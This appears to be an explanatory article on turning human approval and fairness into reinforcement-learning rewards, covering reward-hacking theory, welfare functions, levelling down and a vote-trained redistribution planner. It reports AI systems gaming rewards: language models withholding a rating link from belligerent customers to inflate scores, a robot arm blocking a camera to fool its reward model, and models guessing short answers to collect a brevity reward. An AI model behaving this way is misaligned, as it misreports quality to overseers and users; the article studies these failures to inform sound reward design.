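# Human approval as a reward: how fairness becomes a training signal and how it is exploited

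## Reward, approval and fairness

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, for what it does or brings about. Training changes the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go and poker, and companies also use the method in training chat assistants.

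Training optimizes an agent only for its reward. To make an agent treat people fairly, or act in a way most people accept, developers therefore need a number that represents fairness or acceptance. They commonly use human approval. People vote, give ratings or pick the better of two options, and their judgements become the reward. Approval is much easier to record than fairness, but much of the trouble comes from using it as a substitute.

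### The reinforcement learning loop

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) imagine a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as where the robot is and which rooms are still dirty. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as driving to the next room or cleaning the current one. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, the *reward function* returns a number (say, one point for each room cleaned), and the robot acts again.

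The *return* is the total reward over an episode. Researchers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability and samples from them. The value of a policy, written J, is its average return. During training, the agent tries different actions, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards those followed by higher returns.

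A designer's aim affects training only through the reward function, so anything the designer leaves out of that function has no effect. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaning robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter. Its owner wants a clean house, but the robot can earn the same reward by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cabinets, which is presumably quicker than tidying. Visible clutter is a *proxy*, a measured quantity that the designer optimises in place of the real goal. *Reward misspecification* is the mismatch between the reward function and the aim behind it.

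### Approval, interest and fairness

A designer who cares about the people an agent affects could be aiming for approval, interest or fairness. *Approval* is a person's recorded favourable judgement. A person's *interest* is what is good for that person, whether or not they notice. *Fairness* is about how benefits and burdens compare between people. Any two of them can diverge, even in a very small case, but the three often rise and fall together, which makes it easy to treat one as a stand-in for another.

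Suppose three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Cem, own a fund of twelve coins. An equal split would give each of them four, but somebody proposes six for Ana, six for Ben and nothing for Cem. The proposal beats the equal split by two votes to one, though few people would call it fair. It has *majority acceptance*, which means that more than half of the voters prefer it to a stated alternative.

People can approve of a choice that leaves them worse off when they judge it on partial information. For example, three neighbours might vote on whether to spend a shared fund now, which pays each of them four coins, or invest part of it, which pays each of them three coins this year and two the next. If the ballot lists only this year's payments, all three will probably vote to spend, and each will end up with one coin less than if they had invested.

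Self-interest and fairness can conflict when everyone gains but some gain more than others. The neighbours could put the fund into a machine that earns ten coins for Ana, who has the largest field, and five each for Ben and Cem. All three would get more than the four coins each from an equal split, but Ana would get five more than each of the others. Someone who judges fairness by the size of that gap will reject the machine, while someone who judges it by how much the worst-off receive will want it. Welfare functions, which are formulas that combine several people's returns into one score, differ in how they rank such options.

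### How approval becomes a number

The simplest way to turn approval into a reward is to count votes. An agent that proposes a division might receive the share of votes in favour, or one point for winning and zero for losing. A count ignores how strongly people feel. Against an equal split, giving Ana and Ben six each and Cem nothing wins the same two votes as giving them five each and Cem two. The result also depends on the alternative. The division that gives Cem nothing beats the equal split, but it would lose to one that gives Ana seven, Ben nothing and Cem five, because Ana and Cem would both get more.

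Ratings let people express degrees of approval, and they are usually averaged over whoever responds, so anyone who can choose the respondents can influence the average. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) had language models act as customer service agents and instructed them to share a rating link at the end of each conversation. Some simulated customers were friendly and satisfied, while others were belligerent. The researchers measured how much more often a model left out the link for belligerent customers, which raises the average rating without improving the service.

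This was one of eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't intend. Every frontier model in the study did this at least some of the time in most of the settings. In four pairs of open-weight models, the version with additional reinforcement learning for reasoning did it 32% to 170% more often across the suite than its predecessor. Most of the models were from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The ratings were never used in training, so the test measured a tendency the models already had.

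A third method is needed when an agent must practise for far longer than any human can watch. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, put the cost of direct human reward at hundreds or thousands of hours. They trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict what people would approve of, and used its output as the reward. The process has three parts, which run side by side:

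1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the reward that the model predicts.
2. A person sees two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model updates its scores to fit all the comparisons so far.

Contractors typically took three to five seconds to make a comparison. Their feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious formula.

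The link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives option A the score s(A) and option B the score s(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who will win. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. With that correction, the predicted probability cannot exceed 95%.

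The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a hundred points to every score changes no prediction. The comparisons therefore don't determine a zero point, and the team rescaled the scores to average zero. This loses information that matters to a designer interested in fairness, because a high score means only that people would pick the option over the others on offer. The least unfair of several bad options can get a high score.

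Developers of chat assistants use the same method with written answers in place of clips. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preferences between answers, then optimise the language model against the reward model. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

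Asking annotators about ethics or fairness collects different data from asking what they like, but it doesn't close the gap. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), for example, applies the formula to self-driving cars, with annotators who pick the more ethically appropriate of two driving sequences. The reward is still a prediction of what the annotators will choose, so it leaves out whatever they overlook.

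### What counts as reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means gaining more reward through behaviour that serves the designer's aim less well. Skalse and colleagues turned this into a mathematical definition. Take two reward functions, a proxy and the true one, together with a set of policies the agent might end up with. The two functions are *hackable* if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

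J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the two reward functions are unhackable.

In the cleaning robot example, cleaning the attic, bedroom or kitchen is truly worth one point per room. If the designer rewards only the attic, a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy return from zero to one, while its true return falls from two to one. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom is safe, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because no change in which rooms it cleans can then raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

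That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Suppose a robot that always cleaned only the kitchen now tosses a coin, cleaning only the attic on heads and only the kitchen on tails. Its proxy return rises from zero to one half, while its true return falls from one to one half.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues makes this general. It covers any environment with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all stationary stochastic policies (stationary means that the action probabilities depend only on the current state), a proxy and a true reward are unhackable in just two cases:

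- The two functions are *equivalent*: they put all policies in the same order, ties included.
- At least one of them is *trivial*: it gives every policy the same value.

The abstract of the paper mentions only the constant function, but the theorem has both exceptions.

The reason is geometric. A policy's value is a sum, over every state and action, of the reward there times the discounted number of times the policy ends up there. Each policy can therefore be pictured as a point whose coordinates are those visit counts, and each reward function as an uphill direction. If two uphill directions differ at all, some step goes up along one and down along the other. When the set of policies leaves room to step in every direction around some point (that is, when it contains an open set), the step lands on another policy and the pair is hackable. Restricting attention to policies that come close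 to the best return, or to policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't help, because these sets still have this room.

A finite list of policies is different, because the step that would cause hacking may lead to a policy that isn't on the list. Skalse and colleagues prove that, on such a list, every reward function can be paired with another that is unhackable with respect to it and is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the main theorem differently and adds a small condition to the finite case, that the visit counts of the listed policies must not all lie on one line.

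To count as unhackable, a vote or a rating would have to rank every possible policy exactly as the designer's aim does, and it's hard to imagine one that would. But the definition is strict, arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues concede, and a proxy that counts as hackable may never be hacked in practice. A single pair of policies ranked in reverse is enough, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find it. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle earn a poor dishwashing score by solving climate change instead, but it won't discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes.

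### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition of reward hacking that would separate reasonable proxies from absurd ones and specify how bad an outcome must be to count. They based both criteria on a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving before optimisation begins. A proxy qualifies as reasonable if its rewards correlate positively with the true rewards across the states and actions that the base policy visits, with r as the strength of the correlation. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy does. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues still stands, but under this definition hacking depends on whether optimisation leaves the designer worse off than before, rather than on whether any reversal exists.

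One of their tests used a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars drive among many human-like ones. The true reward was the negative of total commute time, and the proxy was average speed. The two correlate well under ordinary driving. When trained to maximise average speed, the automated cars learned to block the on-ramp, so the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramp stood still. The true return, in thousands, fell from −2.28 under the base policy to −57.38. Neither reward included fairness, and the delay fell entirely on the drivers on the ramp.

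The new definition also comes with a guarantee. Measure gains against the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² measures how far the states and actions that the new policy visits have drifted from those of the base policy. At r = 0.9 each unit of √χ² costs about 0.44 of proxy gain, and at r = 0.5 about 0.87. A designer can therefore subtract a penalty for drift from the reward. In the traffic test the best version of this penalty brought the true return to −1.15, better than the base policy and not far from the −0.93 of an agent trained directly on commute time. Developers of chat assistants already apply a related penalty, to slow the point at which a language model starts to exploit its reward model.

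The guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes visits, and Laidlaw and colleagues don't promise that any improvement is achievable. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward can be in situations the base policy never reaches. Their method trains the agent against the least favourable reward function that the correlation allows.

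The choice of benchmark also matters, especially when fairness is the aim. If the base policy already treats some group badly, a new policy that treats them just as badly passes the test. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead define performance as detrimental when it falls below what would have happened with no agent. Suppose the base policy is a simple tax-setting program that would do worse than the tax rules already in force. A new agent could beat that program and still be detrimental if it did worse than the existing rules, which would have stayed in force with no agent.

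### Who can exploit an approval reward

The definitions above concern a trained agent that gains approval through behaviour the approvers would reject if they saw all of it, as with the unsent rating link. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot arm that learned to get undeserved reward from the reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. In such cases, the environment and the reward function stay fixed and only the agent's policy changes.

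A *social planner* is an agent that sets taxes, payments or other rules for a group, and its reward depends on how the group fares. The agents it governs have their own rewards and can also learn. If a planner taxes whatever income people report in a given month, they may learn to report it in a different month. The planner's rules then stop having the effects they had in training, even though the planner hasn't changed. Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique, which holds that rules built on a model of people's behaviour can fail once people adapt to the rules. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites the critique as related to its own subject.

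The people whose approval supplies the reward can also steer the agent by what they choose to approve. Ana and Ben did this when they voted Cem's share to themselves. An agent trained on such votes would learn to pay two people with the third person's money, which is precisely what its reward function scores. Whether Ana and Ben exploited the vote depends on what the designer meant it to measure. It accurately recorded what each voter wanted, but if it was meant to measure fairness, it let them pass off their own gain as a fair division.

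## Writing a fairness criterion as a reward formula

A designer who can measure what each person receives can also train an agent to be fair without voters, by using the score from a welfare function as the reward. The designer decides what counts as fair by choosing the function.

Suppose an agent can manage the fund that Ana, Ben and Cem share in four ways. Some uses of the fund earn more than others, so the totals differ. In coins for Ana, Ben and Cem, in that order, the outcomes are:

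- A = (10, 2, 2)
- B = (5, 4, 3)
- C = (3.5, 3.5, 3.5)
- D = (0, 6, 4)

### Four welfare functions

Write u₁, …, uₙ for the returns of n people. The *sum*, u₁ + … + uₙ, is the utilitarian welfare function. The *minimum* is the return of the worst-off person, and an agent that maximises it follows the max-min rule. The *Nash product* is u₁ × … × uₙ. The *generalized Gini function* sorts the returns from smallest to largest and puts the most weight on the smallest:

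G(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

Here u₍₁₎ is the smallest return and u₍ₙ₎ the largest, and the weights usually add up to one. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, outcome B scores 3/2 + 4/3 + 5/6, or about 3.67.

| Outcome | Sum | Minimum | Nash product | Gini function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 2, 2) | **14** | 2 | 40 | 3.33 |
| B = (5, 4, 3) | 12 | 3 | **60** | **3.67** |
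| C = (3.5, 3.5, 3.5) | 10.5 | **3.5** | 42.9 | 3.5 |
| D = (0, 6, 4) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 |

A has the largest sum because Ana's ten coins make up for the little that Ben and Cem get. C has the largest minimum, and B scores highest on the other two. In the Nash product, an extra coin counts for more when it goes to someone who has few. Raising Ben from two coins to three increases the product by half, while raising Ana from ten to eleven increases it by a tenth.

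The Gini result depends heavily on the weights, and the mathematics does not determine which weights are right. A wins with weights of 0.4, 0.33 and 0.27, but C wins with 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

### Efficiency, impartiality and equity

In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) require three properties of a fair welfare function:

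- *Efficiency*: if somebody gains and nobody loses, the score goes up.
- *Impartiality*: the score stays the same when people swap places, so (5, 4, 3) and (3, 5, 4) score equally.
- *Equity*: moving some amount from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the score, provided the amount is smaller than the gap between them. Economists call this the Pigou-Dalton principle.

| Function | Efficiency | Impartiality | Equity |
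|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | yes | yes | no |
| Minimum | only weakly | yes | only weakly |
| Nash product | if all returns are positive | yes | if all returns are positive |
| Gini function | yes | yes | yes |

The sum fails equity because moving a coin from Ana to Ben leaves the total unchanged. The minimum never falls when somebody gains, but it often doesn't rise either. For example, (3, 3, 3) and (3, 9, 9) both score 3. The Nash product is zero whenever anyone gets nothing, so Outcome D would still score zero if Ben and Cem got 600 and 400 coins.

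Designers who combine a fairness score with another reward also need the two to be in the same units. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, study platforms such as taxi services, which have their own revenue to consider alongside the drivers' earnings. They require a fairness measure to return c when every participant gets c. On outcome C, where everyone gets 3.5, the minimum and the Gini function both return 3.5, but the sum returns 10.5 and the Nash product 42.9. Taking the cube root of the product gives the geometric mean, which returns 3.5 and keeps the same ranking.

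### The alpha-fair family

The sum, the Nash product and the minimum belong to one family with a single adjustable number, α. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) use it in *FairDICE*, a method for learning fair policies from recorded data. Each person's return goes through a curve, and the results are added up:

W(u) = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α) for α ≠ 1, and W(u) = Σ log uᵢ for α = 1

At α = 0, the formula is the sum. At α = 1, it ranks outcomes in the same order as the Nash product, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches that of the minimum. Among the neighbours' four outcomes, A ranks first until α is slightly above 0.5, B from there to about 6.7, and C beyond that. When α is 1 or more, a return of zero makes the score minus infinity. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses this family of formulas as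 the shared objective of cooperating agents, and adds a positive constant inside the formula to avoid this problem.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can directly maximise a weighted sum with a fixed weight for each person, which would be simpler, but no choice of weights makes B the sole winner. Each person's return under B is the average of their returns under A and D (Ana's 5, for example, is the average of 10 and 0). B's weighted sum is therefore always the average of A's and D's, and at least one of those will match or beat it. Kim and colleagues point out that, more generally, searching over fixed weights doesn't reliably find the policy with the highest welfare. Their method adjusts the weights during training. For the Nash product, each weight ends up as one divided by that person's return, so people with lower returns get larger weights.

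They tested this in a small grid world of four rooms with three goals, each counted as a separate interest. The training data were 300 episodes of random movement. A policy trained on the sum headed for the nearest goal, while one trained on the Nash product visited all three about equally. Jain's index, which equals 1 when all returns are equal and 1/3 when one of three interests gets everything, rose from 0.50 with the sum to 0.996 with the Nash product. Total return fell only slightly, from 0.086 to 0.082, though the interests in this test were locations on a map rather than people.

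### The outcome that wins every vote

Now suppose the neighbours vote, and each prefers whichever outcome gives them more. D beats each of A, B and C by two votes to one, because Ben and Cem both get more under D than under the others. Yet D comes last on all four welfare functions. It has the smallest total, so Ben and Cem's combined gains are smaller than Ana's loss.

The designer might treat B as the existing arrangement and reward the agent with the share of votes its proposal wins against B. C wins one of the three votes and D wins two. An agent that switches from C to D doubles its reward, while the sum falls from 10.5 to 10, the minimum from 3.5 to 0, the Nash product from 42.9 to 0 and the Gini score from 3.5 to 2.33. Because vote share rises while all four welfare functions fall, it is a hackable proxy for each of them under the definition of Skalse and colleagues. The example assumes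 selfish voters. D would lose if Ben or Cem cared enough about Ana's share to vote against it.

Majority votes also violate impartiality in a way that no choice of welfare function can fix. Suppose B's three payouts are reassigned among the same three people. By two votes to one, (3, 5, 4) beats (5, 4, 3), (4, 3, 5) beats (3, 5, 4), and (5, 4, 3) beats (4, 3, 5), so the majority preferences form a cycle. Every impartial function scores the three outcomes equally, and no function can score each outcome higher than the one it beats. A reward based on majority votes therefore needs a fixed alternative for people to vote against.

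### Averaging before or after scoring

When chance affects the outcome, the designer has to decide whether to apply the welfare function before or after averaging over episodes. The *welfare of expected returns* is found by averaging each person's return over many episodes and then applying the welfare function to those averages. *Expected welfare* is found by applying the function to the returns from each episode and then averaging the scores. An agent that receives the welfare score as its reward at the end of every episode is trained on expected welfare.

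Suppose a coin flip gives one of two people 10 and the other 0. Each has an expected return of 5, so the geometric mean and the minimum of the expected returns are both 5. But someone gets 0 in every episode, so the expected welfare is 0 under either function. Compared with a certain 4 for each person, the coin flip therefore has a higher welfare of expected returns (5 against 4) but a lower expected welfare (0 against 4). If welfare is the sum of returns, the coin flip scores 10 either way, because the order of adding and averaging doesn't change the result.

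By Jensen's inequality, expected welfare can't exceed the welfare of expected returns for any concave function, including the minimum, the Gini function and the geometric mean. Scoring the expected returns can therefore make two bad outcomes look like a good one. If the agent flips a coin between A and D, the neighbours' expected returns are 5, 4 and 3, the same as in B. The Gini score of those averages is 3.67, the best in the table. But the average of the Gini scores of A and D is 2.83, and both outcomes score below B and C.

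Researchers disagree about whether to apply the welfare function before or after taking the expectation. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses expected welfare, so that a policy doesn't count as fair if it is unfair in every episode and evens out only on average. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* that fair treatment requires the welfare of expected returns.

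The latter has some merit when the good can't be divided. If there is one prize, always giving it to the same person and flipping a coin for it both have an expected welfare of zero by the geometric mean, though most people would consider the coin fairer. When the flip is repeated every day, the choice matters much less, provided an episode lasts long enough for the luck to even out. A reward calculated over one-day episodes will penalise unevenness that would mostly disappear in a year's total.

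The order also determines how hard the problem is. Tu and colleagues apply their fairness measures to expected returns and prove that, when all participants are interchangeable, the agent can simply maximise the platform's reward plus the participants' average, as long as its policy treats everyone alike. This works because randomising which participant gets which role under any policy gives everyone the same expected return, equal to the old average, and no concave, impartial measure can score these equal returns lower than the original unequal ones. Taxi drivers in such a system may still end the year with very different returns, because a fair lottery over good and bad routes counts as equal treatment in the proof.

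### Why fairness needs a memory

A standard reward function depends only on the current state and action, but whether an action is fair often depends on what people received before. Siddique, Li and Cao give an example with two people and Gini weights of 0.8 on the lower amount and 0.2 on the higher. Ana already has 10 coins and Ben has none, and the agent can give Ben 10 coins or give each of them 5. If the function scores only the new coins, the even split scores 5 and giving Ben everything scores 2. If it scores the totals, giving Ben everything leaves both with 10 coins and scores 10, while the even split leaves Ana with 15 and Ben with 5 and scores 7.

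If Ben had been the one with 10 coins, the same gift to Ben would have led to (0, 20), which scores 4, and the split would have been better because it scores 7. The available actions and the new payouts are the same in both cases. A reward that doesn't depend on the past has to give each action the same number in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

The usual remedy is to add each person's running total to the state. Siddique and colleagues, in the paper on inference-time alignment, then define the reward for each step as the change in welfare it causes:

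reward = φ(R + r) − φ(R)

where φ is the welfare function, R the totals so far and r the new payouts. Starting from (10, 0), which scores 2, giving Ben the 10 coins earns a reward of 8, and splitting them earns 5. Over an episode the intermediate scores cancel, so the rewards add up to the final welfare minus the starting welfare. The agent can then learn by any standard method.

The paper's theorem shows that the average return under the new reward equals expected welfare, although the paper presents this as a way to maximise the welfare of expected returns. These quantities can differ when who ends up ahead depends on chance. Kim and colleagues work with expected returns instead, and they don't need the running totals. They optimise how often the policy visits each state and action, which gives a policy that depends only on the current state.

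A practical drawback of running totals is that they never stop growing. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) points out that the number of possible states therefore grows without limit as the process gets longer, and proposes shrinking the old total at every step. If the old total shrinks by a tenth each time and nobody can receive more than 10 coins per step, the remembered total can never exceed 100. The drawback is that past unfairness counts for less over time. After ten steps, a payment of 10 coins counts as about 3.5.

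Final totals can also hide unfairness along the way. If Ana gets every coin from January to June and Ben gets every coin from July to December, they finish the year equal, but Ben has spent six months with nothing. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes fairness over the long term from fairness at every moment or at regular intervals. Each kind of fairness needs a different reward and may need a different memory.

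Even with the right formula, training may not produce a fair policy. Siddique and colleagues compared three standard learning algorithms in a simulated field with four crop patches, where fairness meant harvesting the different crops evenly. One of them, PPO, harvested about 700 units when trained to maximise the total, almost all from one crop. Training PPO on the Gini function cut the total to 483 but raised the harvest of the least-harvested crop from 0.01 to 52. The other two algorithms, trained on the same function, left that figure at 0.05 or below. The team's own method leaves the trained agent unchanged and adjusts its action probabilities with a separate network that takes the running totals as input. This method gave the most even populations in a simulation of sea otters and abalone, but in the crop field it left the least-harvested crop below 0.25. These figures come from only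 five training runs per method.

### Levelling down

Many designers measure inequality and subtract it from the reward. The Gini function used above does this. For three people, with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, it equals the average return minus one sixth of the gap between the best-off and the worst-off. If the penalty were more than one third of the gap, destroying one of the best-off person's coins would raise the reward, because it would lower the average by a third of a coin but the gap by a whole coin.

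With a penalty of 0.4 times the gap, outcome A, (10, 2, 2), scores 1.47, while (2, 2, 2) scores 2. The agent therefore gets a higher reward for destroying eight of Ana's coins, although Ben and Cem gain nothing. This is *levelling down*. No function that satisfies efficiency can reward it, because efficiency requires the score to fall when somebody loses and nobody gains. The minimum scores both outcomes at 2, so it neither rewards nor penalizes levelling down.

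*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that levelling down is defensible only if one values equality above everything else, or if the loss has indirect benefits, such as better opportunities for the disadvantaged group later on. If the loss passed something of value on to the worse-off, it would count as redistribution, not levelling down.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) provides a realistic case by simulating an advertising platform that had to show certain ads equally to men and women while advertisers competed for their attention. When competition was strong, the platform's cheapest way to comply was to show fewer of the ads to men, which lowered men's benefit and left women's unchanged. When the platform also had to keep the number of ad showings the same as before, this levelling down disappeared and the platform bore the cost.

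Meta has run a system of this kind since its 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over discriminatory housing ads. The system adjusts bids in ad auctions so that each group's share of an ad's showings moves closer to its share of the eligible audience. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested it from outside by running 36 pairs of ads that were identical except that one in each pair was labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on.

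In all 18 pairs that measured disparity by race, it was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But with the system, the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. The researchers looked more closely at six pairs that advertised a hair product, and in four of them fewer people in both groups saw the ad. They had to estimate Meta's target shares from ads delivered with the system on, so the evidence for the drop in disparity is partly circular. The figures for reach and cost don't depend on that estimate.

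Part of the problem is that the settlement measures how many times an ad is shown, not how many people see it. An ad shown once each to a hundred men and a hundred times to one woman would score as perfectly equal. The settlement also sets no minimum for how many people an ad must reach. Imana and colleagues tried an alternative that splits the advertising budget, and it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system, so equal treatment did not require the loss.

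### Adding fairness to other rewards

A fairness term is usually one part of a larger reward. The designer multiplies each part by a fixed weight and adds the results. Recent experiments suggest that raising a part's weight produces more of that part much less reliably than designers assume.

In *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues added a fairness penalty to a game in which agents plant, ripen and eat berries. Half of the agents were slow and could move only every second turn. One part of the penalty measured the difference between the rewards that fast and slow agents had already collected, and the other measured the difference between the rewards they were expected to collect. The team gave each part a weight between 0 and 1 and trained separate policies for many combinations of weights.

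The best settings cut the disparity between fast and slow agents by 50% to 60%. In the most equal setting, however, the fast agents lost 56% of their rewards and the slow agents lost 53%. La Malfa and colleagues describe these as comparable sacrifices, but the penalty was meant to help the slow agents. It is also unclear how much fairer the split became, because the penalty measures the absolute gap, which halves if everyone's rewards halve.

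Larger weights didn't reliably bring more equality. That most equal setting used weights of 0 and 0.25, while setting both to 1 left a larger disparity. A different penalty compared games where every agent was fast with games where every agent was slow. In one setting with this penalty, fast agents gained 5% and slow agents gained 18%. But by the measure the penalty targeted, that setting was less fair than the ones where both groups lost a third or more of their rewards.

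One part of a combined reward can crowd out another in language model training. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Designers might reasonably want both, and short correct answers were possible. The researchers scored each model by the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct.

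A model with four billion parameters scored 63.4% when trained on correctness alone. When a reward for brevity was added with equal weight, the model learned to reply with a guess of about nine tokens, and its score fell to 22.0% even though the combined reward rose. A short answer can earn the brevity point every time, while an attempt to solve a hard problem might succeed only 60% of the time. If the two points are worth the same and the model can't get both, guessing earns an average of 1 point, compared with 0.6 for trying to solve the problem. Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of training with two yes-or-no rewards, that any rule treating the rewards equally leads the model to the easier one, even if it starts out favouring the harder one.

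The score was still only 21.3% with correctness weighted at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, which in theory should have fixed this. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same problem and rescales their rewards by how much those rewards vary. When none of the answers is correct, as on the problems the model finds hardest, only brevity varies, and the rescaling turns a difference of 0.1 into the same training signal as a difference of 1. In a second test, which replaced brevity with a pointless reward for negative answers, the 0.9 and 0.1 weights worked for the larger model, which scored 61.6%, but a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell to 4.0%.

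Their remedy is a gate that rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. With it, the larger model scored 58.1% and its answers were 44% shorter than with a reward for correctness alone. The study included no fairness reward, but rewarding equality has the same weakness whenever an agent can achieve it easily, for instance by giving everyone nothing. A designer could gate that reward too, by granting it only when nobody receives less than they otherwise would have. The requirement that the simulated ad platform keep up its number of showings worked in much the same way. A gate needs one reward to take priority over the rest, and Li and colleagues leave open what to do when several are equally important, as they may be for a planner that has to weigh a group's total income against its distribution.

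## A redistribution scheme trained to win majority votes

A designer who doesn't want to decide how to weigh a group's total income against its distribution can leave the decision to the people affected by training an agent to win their votes. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), most of them at Google's DeepMind, did this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. They trained a social planner to divide the proceeds of a shared investment, and its reward was the number of votes it could expect to win. Real players preferred its scheme to three standard ways of dividing the money. The scheme also favoured players who had started with less, although the reward contained no measure of fairness.

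### The investment game

Four players play a ten-round game. In each round, every player receives an *endowment* of coins and decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a *referee*, which can be a fixed rule or a trained planner, pays all of it back to the players. Players also keep the coins they didn't contribute.

One of the four, the *head* player, receives 10 coins a round. The other three are *tail* players, who all receive the same amount: 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the group. The researchers assigned these roles at random, and nobody's endowment changed during a session. A group with endowments of (10, 2, 2, 2) has a Gini coefficient of 0.38, which Koster and colleagues compare to present-day Russia. (The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is zero when everyone has the same.)

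The referee's rule determines whether contributing is worthwhile. The researchers took three baseline rules from political philosophy:

- *Strict egalitarian*: everyone gets an equal share of the fund. A player who contributes a coin adds 1.6 coins to the fund but gets back only 0.4, so each player earns most by contributing nothing.
- *Libertarian*: each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in. Contributing everything is the best choice for everyone, but the rich stay rich.
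- *Liberal egalitarian*: players share the fund in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that they contributed. A tail player who contributes 2 coins out of 2 gets as much as a head player who contributes 10 out of 10.

If everyone in a (10, 2, 2, 2) group contributes everything, the fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6. The libertarian rule then pays 16 coins to the head player and 3.2 to each tail player. Both egalitarian rules pay everyone 6.4, so the head player would have done better to keep the 10 coins. But if the head player keeps them, the liberal egalitarian rule can pay the tail players only 3.2 each.

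In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players with small endowments learned to contribute more, but the head player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the tail players were poorer. A planner trained to win votes therefore can't just pay the tail players as much as possible, because most of the money comes from the head player.

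### Training on simulated voters

The planner needed millions of games to learn from, so the team built simulated players and trained it on those. Their method is a loop with four steps:

1. *Collect.* People play the game under various rules. The pilot studies supplied data from about 4,000 participants.
2. *Imitate.* A neural network learns to predict how many coins a person will contribute next, from everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts so far. Copies of this network serve as simulated players.
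3. *Optimise.* Reinforcement learning adjusts the planner to win more votes from the simulated players.
4. *Test.* New people play under the planner and a rival, then vote. Their games join the data, and the loop can begin again.

The planner is also a neural network. In each round it receives each player's endowment, contribution, and the fraction of the endowment contributed. It outputs each of the four players' share of the fund, with the shares adding up to one. Because it has to pay out the whole fund, it can't level down by destroying coins, but it can shrink the fund by discouraging players from contributing. Each of its 10,000 training updates used 512 simulated games under the planner and 512 under a rival, for a total of about five million games under the planner.

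To choose the rival, the researchers placed the three baseline rules in a larger family with two adjustable numbers, v and w:

payout = v × relative part + (1 − v) × absolute part

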